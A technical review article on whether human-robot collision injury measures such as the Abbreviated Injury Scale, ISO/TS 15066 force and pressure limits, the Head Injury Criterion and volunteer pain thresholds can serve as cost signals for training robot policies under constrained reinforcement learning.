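# Using human-robot collision injury metrics as costs for learned robot policies

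## What collision research measures and what a training cost needs

Collision research in robotics is the study of what happens to a human body when a robot strikes, presses on or traps it. Researchers have driven robot arms into crash-test dummies, pushed probes against volunteers until the volunteers reported pain, and swung weighted pendulums into animal tissue. Engineers use the results to decide how fast and how forcefully a robot may move near people. Robot-learning researchers train a policy, the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next, by rewarding useful behaviour, and some also assign a cost to behaviour they want to prevent. Injury measurements were devised for other uses, such as rating a car or approving a machine for a factory floor, but they look like natural candidates for that cost because they already put numbers on harm.

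If a robot arm with a reflected mass of 4 kg hits a person at 1 m/s while reaching across a table, that mass carries 2 joules of kinetic energy. Reflected mass is the mass the person feels in the direction of the blow. It changes with the arm's pose and is usually well below the arm's total mass. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes the crash tests this example is based on. In those tests, a 14 kg lightweight arm from the German Aerospace Center hit a dummy at speeds from 0.2 to 2 m/s, in a pose with about 4 kg of reflected mass.

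A training log that records only whether a collision occurred would not distinguish harmless contact from a fracture. Haddadin and colleagues observed no injury when a robot arm struck a volunteer's chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 m/s and his head at up to 1.5 m/s. They tested only one volunteer, but dummy tests had predicted the result. The team then simulated the same type of arm hitting an upper jaw that could not move away. The contact force was 0.6 kN at 1 m/s, which did not break the bone, and 1.2 kN at 2 m/s, which did. The team put the bone's fracture force at 0.66 kN, so even the slower impact came close to breaking it. In the same simulation at 2 m/s, a 2,350 kg industrial robot produced 23.6 kN.

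### Kinds of contact and kinds of limit

The volunteer and the simulated jaw differ in their freedom to move. In an unconstrained contact, the struck body part can move away, so some of the arm's energy goes into moving it rather than compressing it. How easily it moves depends on its effective body mass, the mass with which it resists the push. In a constrained contact, also called clamping, a table, a wall or another link of the robot holds the body part in place, and the tissue absorbs the energy by deforming. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, treat clamping as the limiting case in which the effective body mass is infinite. Haddadin and colleagues cite a report by the United Auto Workers, an American trade union, in which clamping accounts for most injuries around robots.

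Contacts also change character as they go on. The ISO documents discussed below put a boundary at 0.5 seconds. The transient phase comes before it and contains the impact peak; the quasi-static phase comes after it and consists of sustained pressing. Crossing this boundary with the freedom to move gives the four scenarios that Kirschner, Yang and colleagues set out in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024). For the arm at the table they look like this:

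| | Transient phase (first 0.5 s) | Quasi-static phase (after 0.5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | The arm knocks a forearm aside | The arm keeps pushing a forearm that can still give way |
| Constrained | The arm drives a hand into the table top | The arm goes on pressing the hand against the table |

Different properties of the robot govern the two phases of a collision. Mass and speed determine the impact peak, which lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds when the lightweight arm hit the dummy's head at 2 m/s. Haddadin and colleagues tried several collision-detection schemes and found that none reduced the injury scores, because the motors could not remove the arm's kinetic energy in so little time. The harm from a hard impact therefore depends on how the arm was moving before contact, so a policy has to slow the arm before it touches anyone.

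The force of sustained pressing depends instead on motor torque and pose. A nearly outstretched arm can push with very large force even though its tip moves slowly, as a person can with a locked elbow. Speed alone therefore doesn't indicate this hazard. In the same team's analysis, a rigid version of the arm with no collision detection could break a trapped upper jaw if contact began more than 27 cm short of full extension. Collision detection with a threshold of 10% of the maximum joint torque reduced the dangerous range to about 2 cm.

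The shape of whatever touches the skin also matters. A blunt surface spreads the load, and force describes it reasonably well. A small or edged surface concentrates the load, so pressure is the better measure. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) reports two pendulum trials on volunteers that illustrate this. In one, 16.5 kg at 1 m/s produced a peak force of 928 N and a peak pressure of 80 N/cm², and the volunteer rated the pain at 3. In the other, 16.6 kg at 1.1 m/s produced 292 N, less than a third of the force, but the pressure reached 366 N/cm² and the pain rating was 4.

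The difference is greater with real edges. Kirschner and colleagues swung metal impactors into pig feet, which stood in for human hands that were free to recoil. In trials with the lighter of their two simulated arms, at impact speeds up to 1 m/s and robot masses of 3 to 9 kg, a wedge never cut the skin, while an impactor shaped like the corner of a tetrahedron cut it 25% of the time. They note that existing pain limits, which come from blunt contacts, are hard to apply to such shapes.

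Finally, experiments differ in when the researcher stops them. A pain limit is the load at which volunteers first report pain, and an injury limit is the load at which tissue or bone shows damage. Behrens and Elkmann, of the Fraunhofer IFF research institute, used both. They defined pain onset as the moment when a feeling of pressure turns into pain, and injury onset as a bruise or swelling. In their preliminary results, the force and pressure thresholds for pain were higher than those for injury. The injury study was a small pilot on the arm and hand, and a bruise is a mild injury, so the finding does not invalidate pain limits. It does mean that a robot that stays below a pain limit cannot be assumed to cause no injury.

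### The Abbreviated Injury Scale

Researchers need a common scale of severity to compare a bruise with a broken jaw. They usually use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which dates from 1969 and belongs to the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM). It codes each injury by type, location and severity. The medical guide *Injury Severity Scoring* lists the severity levels as 1 for minor, 2 for moderate, 3 for serious, 4 for severe, 5 for critical and 6 for unsurvivable. A simple linear skull fracture, for example, is AIS 2. Robot researchers commonly add a 0 for no injury, which gives the seven categories that Haddadin and colleagues use.

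The official scale starts at 1. According to AAAM's *General AIS FAQs*, level 6 applies only to particular injuries, not to every patient who dies. The scale grades each injury separately, so a person with a cut hand and a cracked rib has two scores. Researchers who want one number often take the higher of the two.

Two properties of the AIS limit its use in training. Its levels mostly reflect threat to life, so they reveal little about pain or about a hand injury that heals badly. The levels are also ranks, and *Injury Severity Scoring* points out that the step from 1 to 2 is not the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Adding them up therefore has no clear meaning. Five minor injuries would total 5, the same as one critical injury, though few people would consider the two equally bad.

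### The ISO contact limits

The best-known safety rule for human-robot contact in factories is a table in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. The table gives a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each region of the body. Much of it is based on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 body locations of 100 healthy adults until pain began. Slow pressing gives quasi-static limits, and for transient contacts the specification permits at least twice as much, on the grounds that tissue tolerates a brief load better than a lasting one. Behrens and Elkmann add that the table mixes values verified on volunteers with unverified values from the literature, and that the specification does not permit sharp contacts or impacts to the head and neck.

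The limits apply to one mode of operation, Power and Force Limiting, in which the robot may touch people as long as it stays below the table's values. How they apply to clamping is less settled. Zanella and colleagues object that the specification handles clamping only through the multiplier between slow and brief contacts, and that its collision model does not represent a body part that cannot recoil. Behrens and Elkmann read the same document as forbidding fast clamping. On their reading, trapping a hand against a tabletop with an arm moving at 1 m/s is a violation whatever the force. Anyone who builds a cost from the table of limits has to choose between these readings.

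ISO revised its main standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2, in 2025. Zanella and colleagues report that the revision incorporated the existing contact limits unchanged as Annex M. The annex is "informative", which in ISO usage means that it is guidance, not a requirement. The drafters also dropped the term "collaborative robot". They state in the introduction, reprinted in the British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), that only an application can be collaborative, and they count the workpiece and the task program as parts of the application. For example, the arm at the table may be fit to work beside people when it holds a foam block but not when it holds a screwdriver.

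The standard covers only workplaces that the public does not enter and where the people present are working adults. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the catalogue page for the standard, lists consumer products, healthcare and service robots in public places among the exclusions. A developer of household robots can use the standard's numbers, but the standard does not support their use in homes, and the Mainz volunteers included no children.

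### Training under a harm budget

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts in a simulated or real environment, receives a reward at each step, and changes so as to collect more reward in future. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, and a ceiling on it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

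Here π is the policy, s_t is the state of the world at step t, and a_t is the robot's action at that step. The reward r measures progress on the task, and the cost c measures harm. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The expectation 𝔼 is the average over the episodes the policy produces. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected summed cost is within the limit d.

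Keeping cost separate from reward lets a designer set a budget for the tolerable amount of harm, in the same units used to measure that harm. Subtracting a penalty from the reward would require the designer to decide how many finished tasks are worth one bruise.

The choice of c matters so much because the formula averages it. Suppose c is 1 for any collision and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.1 per episode, ignoring discounting. A policy that brushes someone's sleeve in one episode out of ten meets the budget, and so does one that breaks someone's jaw equally often. If the designer instead sets c to 1 for a brush and 1,000 for a fracture, the second policy averages 100 and fails. But a policy that breaks one jaw in 10,000 episodes averages 0.1 and still passes, as does the policy that brushes sleeves. Ranking the outcomes correctly is therefore not enough, because the sizes of their costs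 determine how many brushes count the same as one fracture.

Vision-language-action (VLA) policies, a recent and demanding case, are learned models that take in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and often the robot's joint positions, and output the robot's next movements. Developers train most of them by imitation, which adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the actions in recorded demonstrations, as Li, Yin and colleagues explain in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). This objective has no reward or cost. Even if the demonstrations are gentle, the objective doesn't distinguish a gentle error from a violent one, so a developer who wants a harm budget has to add it in a further stage of training.

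### Four tests for a cost

The cost c must rank outcomes by harm. A count of collisions does not, because it ignores severity. Speed is a better measure but still unreliable, because a blow at 2.7 m/s did not injure a shoulder that was free to move, while a slow, nearly straight robot arm can break a trapped jaw. Force is also unreliable when the contact shape varies, as the two pendulum trials showed.

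The cost must also vary over the range of behaviour the policy can produce, because training compares attempts, and a policy learns nothing from two attempts with the same cost. The AIS ranks injuries well enough, but every free impact on the volunteer scored 0 at every speed, so slowing from 1.5 m/s to 0.5 m/s would not lower the cost. Measures from the car industry may have the same problem, since car crash tests usually begin at about 10 m/s and the lightweight arm can reach only 2.7 m/s.

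An ordinary robot simulator tracks positions, velocities, masses and, with varying accuracy, contact forces, but it does not model bruises. The training cost must be computable from the quantities it tracks. Reflected mass can be computed from the arm's pose and the masses of its links. Contact area is harder to obtain because, as Zanella and colleagues note, it depends on the robot's geometry, its tool and its pose at the moment of contact, and is difficult to assess.

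Finally, a developer must be able to check the cost on a real robot with an instrument, without hurting anyone. Force is easy to check this way. Haddadin and colleagues measured force and acceleration directly with sensors mounted on the arm's impactor. Injury is harder to measure, even in studies that are permitted to cause it. Behrens and Elkmann found that inspecting the skin by eye missed injuries and that magnetic resonance imaging was more reliable. Developers cannot scan volunteers after every software update, so the cost must use a quantity that a sensor or dummy can measure in a person's place.

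## Head injury criteria and the robot crash tests

The car industry already has a quantity that a dummy can measure in a person's place. The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) turns the acceleration of a struck head into a single score, and it was the first car-safety measure that robotics researchers borrowed. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, in *Injury Evaluation of Human-Robot Impacts*, use this version:

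$$\mathrm{HIC}_{36}=\max_{t_1,\,t_2}\left\{(t_2-t_1)\left(\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a(t)\,dt\right)^{2.5}\right\},\qquad t_2-t_1\le 36\ \text{ms}$$

Here a(t) is the size of the head's acceleration at time t, in multiples of g (9.81 m/s²). The inner bracket is the average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂. The calculation tries every window of up to 36 milliseconds and keeps the highest result, so low acceleration before and after a blow does not reduce the score. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by 5.7, while doubling the duration only doubles it.

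The exponent comes from a fit to injury data. Researchers at Wayne State University in Detroit had drawn a curve showing how long a head can tolerate a given acceleration, based on skull fractures in cadavers, animal experiments and, for long pulses, volunteers riding sleds. In the 1960s, Charles Gadd noticed that acceleration to the power 2.5, multiplied by duration, stayed near 1,000 along this curve. John Versace reworked Gadd's index into the HIC in 1971. The underlying data therefore cover skull fractures and brain injuries, but not bruises or broken jaws.

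Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, classes a HIC of up to 650 as very low injury and treats 1,000 as the upper limit. It associates a HIC of 650 with a 5% chance of an injury of AIS 3 or worse, and a HIC of 1,000 with a 20% chance.

### A worked example and a unit error

Suppose a heavy robot hits a free head of 4.5 kg and brings it to 2 m/s in 5 milliseconds, at constant acceleration:

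$$a=\frac{2\ \text{m/s}}{0.005\ \text{s}}=400\ \text{m/s}^2\approx 41\,g,\qquad \mathrm{HIC}\approx 0.005\times 40.8^{2.5}\approx 53$$

A score of 53 is about a twelfth of Euro NCAP's 650, which puts the blow in the best band of the car rating. But accelerating 4.5 kg at 400 m/s² takes 1,800 N, nearly three times the 660 N that breaks an upper jaw. The forehead is stronger: in simulations at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), it withstood 3.5 kN and broke at 4.4 kN, although Haddadin and colleagues cite older work in which it broke at 2 to 3 kN when the contact area was small. Both the score and the 1,800 N assume constant acceleration. A real pulse rises and falls, so for the same gain in speed over the same time, its peak force is higher and its HIC is at least as high.

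The formula only works with acceleration in g. Two influential 2004 robotics papers, by Bicchi and Tonietti and by Zinn and colleagues, used m/s² instead. This mistake inflates every score about 300-fold (9.81^2.5 ≈ 301), so the blow above would score 16,000. The DLR team published the first correction in 2007, and Bicchi's group followed in 2008. Later work still used a HIC threshold of 100 for human-robot contact with the unit m^(5/2)/s⁴, which implies acceleration in m/s². That threshold equals about 0.3 on the car scale. Anyone who copies a HIC limit from the robotics literature should check its units first.

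Both 2004 papers proposed arms with flexible joints, because a soft joint should separate the motor's inertia from the part that hits the person. The DLR team simulated its lightweight arm hitting a head at 2 m/s with three joint stiffnesses, and the HIC was 28.8 each time. The joint spring began to load only when the contact was nearly over. The arm's joints were already flexible enough to separate the motor's inertia, so the result does not rule out a benefit from making the joints of stiff industrial arms more flexible.

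### Free impacts

*Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2007) reports the dummy tests behind the example of the arm at the table. The team ran them at the crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC, using a Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal car crashes. They tested only blunt, frontal blows, not sharp edges. Every score for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of Euro NCAP's best band. The same researchers recall in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that this surprised the roboticists but not the ADAC staff, who were used to much faster collisions.

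A certified crash test could cost up to 1,000 euros per impact, so the team built a mechanical head that reproduced the dummy's HIC values and hit it with other robots. *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2008) compares the lightweight arm, which weighs about 15 kg, with industrial robots of 54, 235 and 2,350 kg, whose reflected masses were 12, 67 and 1,870 kg. At speeds up to 2 m/s, the highest HIC value corresponded to about a 0.15% chance of an AIS 3 injury. The two largest robots produced almost the same HIC values despite the 28-fold difference in reflected mass. The 54 kg robot produced lower values than the lightweight arm because its tool sat on a breakaway mount, so only 1.4 kg took part in the impact. The team then ran the largest robot at 2.9 and 3.7 m/s and measured HIC values of 135 and 246, which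 correspond to a 1.2% and a 3.6% chance of an AIS 3 injury on the US road-safety agency's injury curve.

Severity levels off with mass because a free head can only be pushed up to a speed that the robot's own speed determines. Haddadin and colleagues derive this from a model with two masses and a spring between them. The peak contact force is

$$F_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{M_R\,M_H}{M_R+M_H}}\;\sqrt{K}\;v$$

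where M_R is the robot's reflected mass, M_H is the mass of the head, K is the stiffness of the contact and v is the impact speed. As M_R grows, the first square root approaches √M_H and the robot's mass drops out. The team compares being hit by an infinitely heavy robot to running into a wall at the same speed, and 2 m/s is a fast walk. A reflected mass of about 17 kg already produces 90% of the maximum force. The 4 kg arm at the table, striking a 4.5 kg head, produces 69%. Making a light arm lighter therefore still helps, while taking a tonne off a very heavy robot does almost nothing for a free head.

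The team also had the 2,350 kg robot kick a football at its maximum joint speed. The ball landed after 2 metres.

These results hold for heads at moderate speed. In *The “DLR Crash Report”*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues ran further tests with certified dummies at up to 4.2 m/s. The two largest robots again produced similar HIC values at equal speeds, and all values up to 2 m/s stayed in the lowest band. At 4.2 m/s, however, the 235 kg robot scored slightly above 650. In the spring model, HIC grows with speed to the power 2.5, so the earlier value of 246 at 3.7 m/s would predict only about 340. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different robots and heads, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from slow tests. The team also set aside peak acceleration, which had left the lowest band at speeds where the other head measures had not.

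The neck and chest behaved differently from the head. A very heavy robot doesn't slow down when it hits someone, so it keeps pushing after the first few milliseconds and bends the neck while the trunk is still catching up. Neck forces reached very high injury levels only above 4 m/s, but the dummy's neck is much stiffer than a human one and has limited ability to predict neck injury. The chest, when free to move, was the most vulnerable part in collisions with heavy robots. At 2 m/s the largest robot's impact on the chest already exceeded the lowest injury band, and at top speed both large robots compressed the chest to a potentially lethal depth.

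This last result conflicts with *Requirements for Safe Robots*, which calls free chest impacts at up to 2 m/s even less dangerous than head impacts, regardless of the robot's weight. The crash report is the better guide to heavy robots, because it reports compression measured directly on a certified dummy. Its result is also plausible under the spring model, since the trunk is much heavier than the head and the force on it therefore levels off at a much higher robot mass. The chest contact lasted more than 150 milliseconds, compared with about 5 for the head, so the robot had time to press the chest in before the body moved away.

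### Clamped heads and chests

To demonstrate clamping, the team used the 235 kg robot to crack a coconut, which breaks at about the same force as a human forehead. They studied fast clamping of people in simulations where each robot hit a trapped head or chest at 2 m/s and then braked as hard as it could. The table combines Haddadin and colleagues' results for the head with their results for the chest. Ranges cover two ways of braking.

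| Robot's total mass | Reflected mass in free-impact tests | Force on upper jaw | Force on forehead | Chest compression | Viscous criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | 4 kg | 1.2 kN | 3.5 kN | 14 mm | 0.035 m/s |
| 54 kg | 12 kg | 2.2 kN | 6.9 kN | 31 mm | 0.10 m/s |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 5.1 kN | 16.3 kN | 66–67 mm | 0.25 m/s |
| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 23.6 kN | 86.3 kN | 228–245 mm | 0.84–0.89 m/s |

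All four robots broke the jaw, and only the lightweight arm left the forehead intact. When the head cannot move, the peak force no longer levels off as the robot's mass increases. M_H is effectively infinite, so the peak force becomes √(K·M_R)·v, which keeps growing with the robot's mass. The largest robot compressed the chest by about its full depth, which would certainly be fatal, so the exact figure matters little.

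The same formulas apply to the arm at the table. The DLR papers give the upper jaw a stiffness of about 100,000 N/m. A 4 kg reflected mass at 1 m/s then produces about 460 N on the jaw of a free 4.5 kg head and about 630 N on the jaw of a clamped one. The clamped figure agrees with the simulated 0.6 kN. In this model, the jaw of a free head takes about 920 N at 2 m/s and would also break, although every HIC test rated that speed as harmless.

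Haddadin and colleagues conclude that HIC cannot indicate harm in slow clamping. When the lightweight arm straightens against a trapped head, the head barely accelerates, so HIC stays near zero while the force rises. At the stiffness above, the arm reaches 660 N after pressing only 6.6 mm into the jaw. The team leaves the question open for fast clamping, since a head is not rigid and may still accelerate somewhat. When they had the real arm press against a dummy's trapped chest, it compressed the chest by at most 12 mm. This was below the injury threshold but more than twice the compression from the same arm's free impacts.

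In the crash report, the team also tested partial obstruction by placing a barrier next to the dummy's trunk and hitting the head. Raising the barrier from 80 to 160 mm increased the compression force in the neck from 670 to 1,296 N. Most other measures were lower than in free impacts, which Haddadin and colleagues attribute to the dummy's slightly different position. They could not say at what height such a barrier would become lethal.

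### Fracture force, chest compression and the viscous criterion

For the head, the DLR team proposed measuring contact force instead of acceleration and comparing it with the force that breaks the bone in question. This measure is stricter than HIC. In the team's simulated free impacts, heavy robots broke every facial and cranial bone except the forehead at speeds between 0.5 and 1 m/s. The forehead withstood impacts at up to about 2 m/s.

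The team deliberately made these estimates pessimistic, by up to a factor of two. Their model predicts a forehead fracture at an impact energy of 10 J, but in the cadaver drop tests they cite, fractures usually began at 50 J, and one impactor study found them at 37 J. A training cost can err this far towards caution, but a simulated "fracture" does not mean that a real impact would break bone. The cadaver data also vary widely, and the team warns against applying them to children or old people.

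For the chest, the compression criterion is simply the depth to which the robot pushes the chest in. The viscous criterion multiplies the compression, as a fraction of chest depth, by the speed of compression:

$$\mathrm{VC}=\max_t\left[\frac{D(t)}{D_0}\cdot\frac{dD(t)}{dt}\right]$$

D is the compression and D₀ the original depth. Car-safety researchers use this criterion because a fast squeeze can injure organs that would survive a slow squeeze of the same depth. At robot speeds the second factor is small, and in the clamping simulations the criterion became critical only for the largest robot. It is therefore a poor choice for an ordinary robot arm, for much the same reason as HIC.

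Compression and contact force followed the danger much better, but they give different injury levels for light contact. When the team converted its results to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a compression of 14 mm corresponded to no injury, while the 742 N force that caused it corresponded to a level of 1.3. A cost based on injury levels derived from compression would treat the lightweight arm and the 54 kg robot as equally harmless, since both scored 0, even though the compression in millimetres more than doubled from the first to the second. A designer who wants a graded cost should use the physical quantity and convert it to injury levels only for reporting. None of these measures covers cuts and stab wounds, which depend on the tool's edge.

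### HIC as a training cost

HIC correctly ranks the severity of blunt blows to a free head, but it is a poor measure of most other contacts. The score can be close to zero when a trapped jaw breaks, yet reach 50 when a free head is knocked away unharmed. A policy trained to lower HIC could therefore learn to pin a head slowly rather than nudge it aside. Blows to the chest or hand barely affect the score.

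At the speeds of ordinary arms, HIC also gives a policy very little to learn from. If the cost is the probability of injury, it is practically zero for every motion the lightweight arm can make, because the car-industry curve puts the chance of even a minor injury at about 0.000075% at 2 m/s. A HIC budget of 650 would never take effect either. The raw score does vary, from 28.8 at 2 m/s to roughly 5 at 1 m/s if the contact lasts equally long, and a learning algorithm could amplify that difference. But the designer would then need to set a budget of, say, 10, and no injury data distinguish a HIC of 10 from a HIC of 20, so the cost would just be a penalty on speed.

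The score is also awkward to use in a cost summed over time steps, because it describes a whole impact and, like AIS levels, has no clear meaning when added up. Computing it requires simulating a head with realistic contact stiffness at a very short time step. *Collision Detection and Reaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues) describes hard head impacts as short as about 4 milliseconds, which a simulator with 2-millisecond steps would represent with about two samples. The ADAC dummy recorded 20,000 samples per second.

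HIC best meets the requirement that a developer can check the cost on hardware. Crash laboratories routinely measure HIC, and a robotics group can build its own instrument for it, as DLR did with its mechanical head.

There is still a good case for using HIC where robots move fast. Haddadin and colleagues reject it for ordinary human-robot contact but would keep it for competitive robots, such as future football players, whose speeds approach those of car crash tests. They also point out that an arm with springy joints can store energy and release it to move faster than its motors alone could drive it. HIC may also suit falling robots, since an object dropped from 1.5 metres lands at 5.4 m/s and a toppling humanoid's upper body may land at a similar speed. A robot's weight alone is a weaker reason to use HIC, because the HIC of a head that is free to move hardly changes above a few tens of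 kilograms of reflected mass. Heavy robots need a chest injury measure at least as much as they need HIC.

At such speeds, dropping HIC would leave the risk of brain injury unmeasured, because fracture force applies only to bone. A developer could keep HIC as a limit, rejecting any simulated head impact that scores above 650, and use contact force or compression to grade gentler contacts.

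## Pain thresholds from volunteer studies

Contact force can grade the gentler contacts that barely affect the Head Injury Criterion, but this requires knowing how much force causes pain. Dummies can't report pain, so researchers have pressed and struck volunteers to measure it. Pain thresholds vary widely between people, and a table of limits doesn't show that variation.

### The Mainz study

The University of Mainz study behind the ISO pressure limits was a project of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the umbrella organisation of the country's workplace accident insurers. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the procedure. The researchers fixed the volunteer's body part in a rig with vacuum mattresses and aimed a plunger at one of 29 points on the body. The plunger had a square face of 14 by 14 mm with well-rounded edges. A machine pressed it into the skin, increasing the force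 by 2 to 5 newtons per second. The volunteer pressed a button when pain began. Sensors recorded the total force, how far the plunger sank in and the distribution of pressure across its face.

DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) reports about 9,000 usable measurements from 100 volunteers, each tested three times at every point. The study provides no direct evidence about impacts because the force was applied very slowly. Even at 5 N per second, the force takes 28 seconds to reach 140 N, whereas a robot's impact peak lasts a fraction of a second.

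For each point on the body, ISO/TS 15066 sets the limit at the third quartile, or 75th percentile, of the volunteers' pain thresholds (Behrens and Pliske, 2019, *Human-Robot Collaboration*). About three quarters of the volunteers had therefore already pressed the button to signal pain by the time the load reached the limit. This limit is defensible if the aim is to prevent injury, since the pain is slight. But a robot working at the limit would cause slight pain to most of the people it touches.

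### Force limits from older literature

The force limits come from a search of the literature and databases for injuries caused by mechanical loads, which DGUV's research institute carried out before the Mainz results were available. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the institute used these data to derive a first set of limits for impact force, clamping force and pressure, which it published in 2009 as recommendations for robot workplaces. Depending on the risk, the permitted load could be at the pain threshold or at the onset of injury.

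The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based on pain thresholds, while the force limits come largely from literature on minor injury. Four years before the specification was published, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, funded a review of the draft. The review, *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots* (2012), examined the evidence for the force limits, the methods for testing them and whether the approach would protect people adequately. It also considered equipment failures, human behaviour around robots and protective clothing.

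ISO/TS 15066 sets these limits for slow contact with four regions of the body. The pressure limits are given as ranges because most regions contain several measured points.

| Body region | Force limit | Pressure limit | Multiplier for brief contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | Not applied |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 2 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 2 |
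| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 2 |

A contact has to meet both limits. Behrens and Pliske express the combined rule as a permitted force that depends on the contact area A:

$$F_{\text{permitted}}(A)=\begin{cases}p_{\max}\,A & \text{if } A\le F_{\max}/p_{\max}\\ F_{\max} & \text{if } A> F_{\max}/p_{\max}\end{cases}$$

The back of the hand has a force limit of 140 N and a pressure limit of 190 N/cm². A contact reaches both limits at once if its area is 0.74 cm², equal to a square less than 9 mm on a side. The pressure limit is stricter for smaller contacts and the force limit for larger ones. This calculation assumes even pressure across the contact, which is rarely true, so a developer can't safely skip either check.

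Behrens and Pliske give a biological reason for having two limits. Signals from pain-sensing nerve endings converge in the spinal cord, which passes them on only when their sum exceeds a threshold. Either a few strong signals from a small, hard contact or many weak signals from a broad contact can exceed it.

### Doubling the limits for brief contact

When ISO/TS 15066 appeared, the main support for doubling the limits for impacts came from experiments by Yamada and colleagues in the 1990s, in which volunteers tolerated more force in an impact than under slow pressure. The doubling does not apply to the skull, forehead or face. According to a summary on the Machine Building website, *ISO/TS 15066, Robots and robotic devices*, the specification requires preventing contact with these regions "whenever reasonably practicable". This is a weaker requirement than the outright ban on head impacts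 that Behrens and Elkmann describe.

Fraunhofer IFF later tested the multiplier directly in three volunteer studies, which it ran with doctors from Magdeburg's university between 2015 and 2019. Behrens and Pliske compiled the results in their report on the insurers' project FP 430. The studies involved 112 volunteers in five groups and covered 28 of the 29 points. The doctors ruled out the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it, and a blow there might make a volunteer faint and fall.

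The team applied slow pressure with a hand-cranked device like the one in Mainz. For impacts, it strapped the body part in place and swung a pendulum of about 6 or 16 kg into it. The operator raised the impact speed in small steps, up to 1.25 m/s, until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so they wouldn't tense their muscles before impact. The team repeated the tests with two contact shapes, a copy of the Mainz plunger and a foam disc 30 mm across, and collected about 29,000 individual results.

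An impact can't be stopped when it starts to hurt, so the true threshold lies between the last painless blow and the first painful one. The team used the midpoint. If the hardest blow did not hurt, the team recorded its force, which understates the volunteer's threshold.

The ratio of the impact limit to the slow-pressing limit with the foam disc ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the end joint of the forefinger. It averaged about 1.8 over the 28 points, close to the ISO multiplier of 2. But it was below 2 at 17 points, including most of the trunk points and all of the leg points. Doubling the slow-pressing limit therefore sets the impact limit too high at those 17 points and too low for the fingers.

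These ratios are less reliable because the slow tests and the impact tests usually used different groups of volunteers. The same 20 people took both tests at the forehead, temple, jaw muscle and base of the neck, where the ratio was only 1.1 to 1.6. The drafters therefore seem to have been right not to double the limits for the skull and face.

### Agreement with the ISO values

Behrens and Pliske's force limits are directly comparable with ISO's because they also used the 75th percentile. The table shows both sets of limits for blunt contact, with the ISO impact limits calculated by doubling.

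| Body region | ISO, slow | Fraunhofer, slow | ISO, impact | Fraunhofer, impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 50 N | None | 70 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 60–90 N | 280 N | 110–120 N |
| Lower arm | 160 N | 90–110 N | 320 N | 150–190 N |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 130–190 N | 280 N | 250–480 N |

The ISO and Fraunhofer values agree fairly well for the hand, but the ISO impact limit is more than twice the Fraunhofer value for the chest and nearly twice for the lower arm. Some of this gap is expected because the ISO force limits reflect the onset of injury as well as pain, but a robot can comply with them and still regularly hurt people's arms and chests.

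Fraunhofer IFF repeated the Mainz procedure with a control group of 11 people, using the same plunger shape and type of device. The pressure limits were close where bone lies just under the skin, such as on the shin (210 N/cm², compared with Mainz's 220). Fraunhofer's limits for soft tissue were much lower, at 40 N/cm² for the abdomen, compared with Mainz's 140, and 60 for the forearm muscle, compared with 190.

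The sample was only eleven people, but the forces at which they reported pain were much closer to the Mainz values than the pressures were. If the Mainz volunteers had been more tolerant of pain, the forces should have differed as much as the pressures did, so the two teams probably calculated peak pressure differently. Peak pressure is hard to measure, and Fraunhofer's sensor foil did not cover the plunger's whole face, so the team had to estimate the missing values. Behrens and Pliske add that a 2019 South Korean study produced results similar to theirs.

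They conclude that the Mainz pressures do not represent people's actual pain thresholds and recommend replacing them, but the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 kept the Mainz values. A designer who needs a pain measure for blunt contact can rely more on force than on pressure, because laboratories reproduce force better.

### The 2024 trial in South Korea

Force thresholds also depend on how the experiment is done. In a trial published in 2024 as *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, researchers at Kyung Hee University, working with Fraunhofer IFF and the company Safetics, struck 37 men aged 19 to 32 on the upper arm and thigh with a 13 kg pendulum. They raised the speed from 0.8 m/s to at most 2 m/s. They used two metal impactors, a cylinder with a radius of 40 mm and a wedge with its edge rounded to 5 mm. The team left the body parts free to move, as they would be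 in most accidents.

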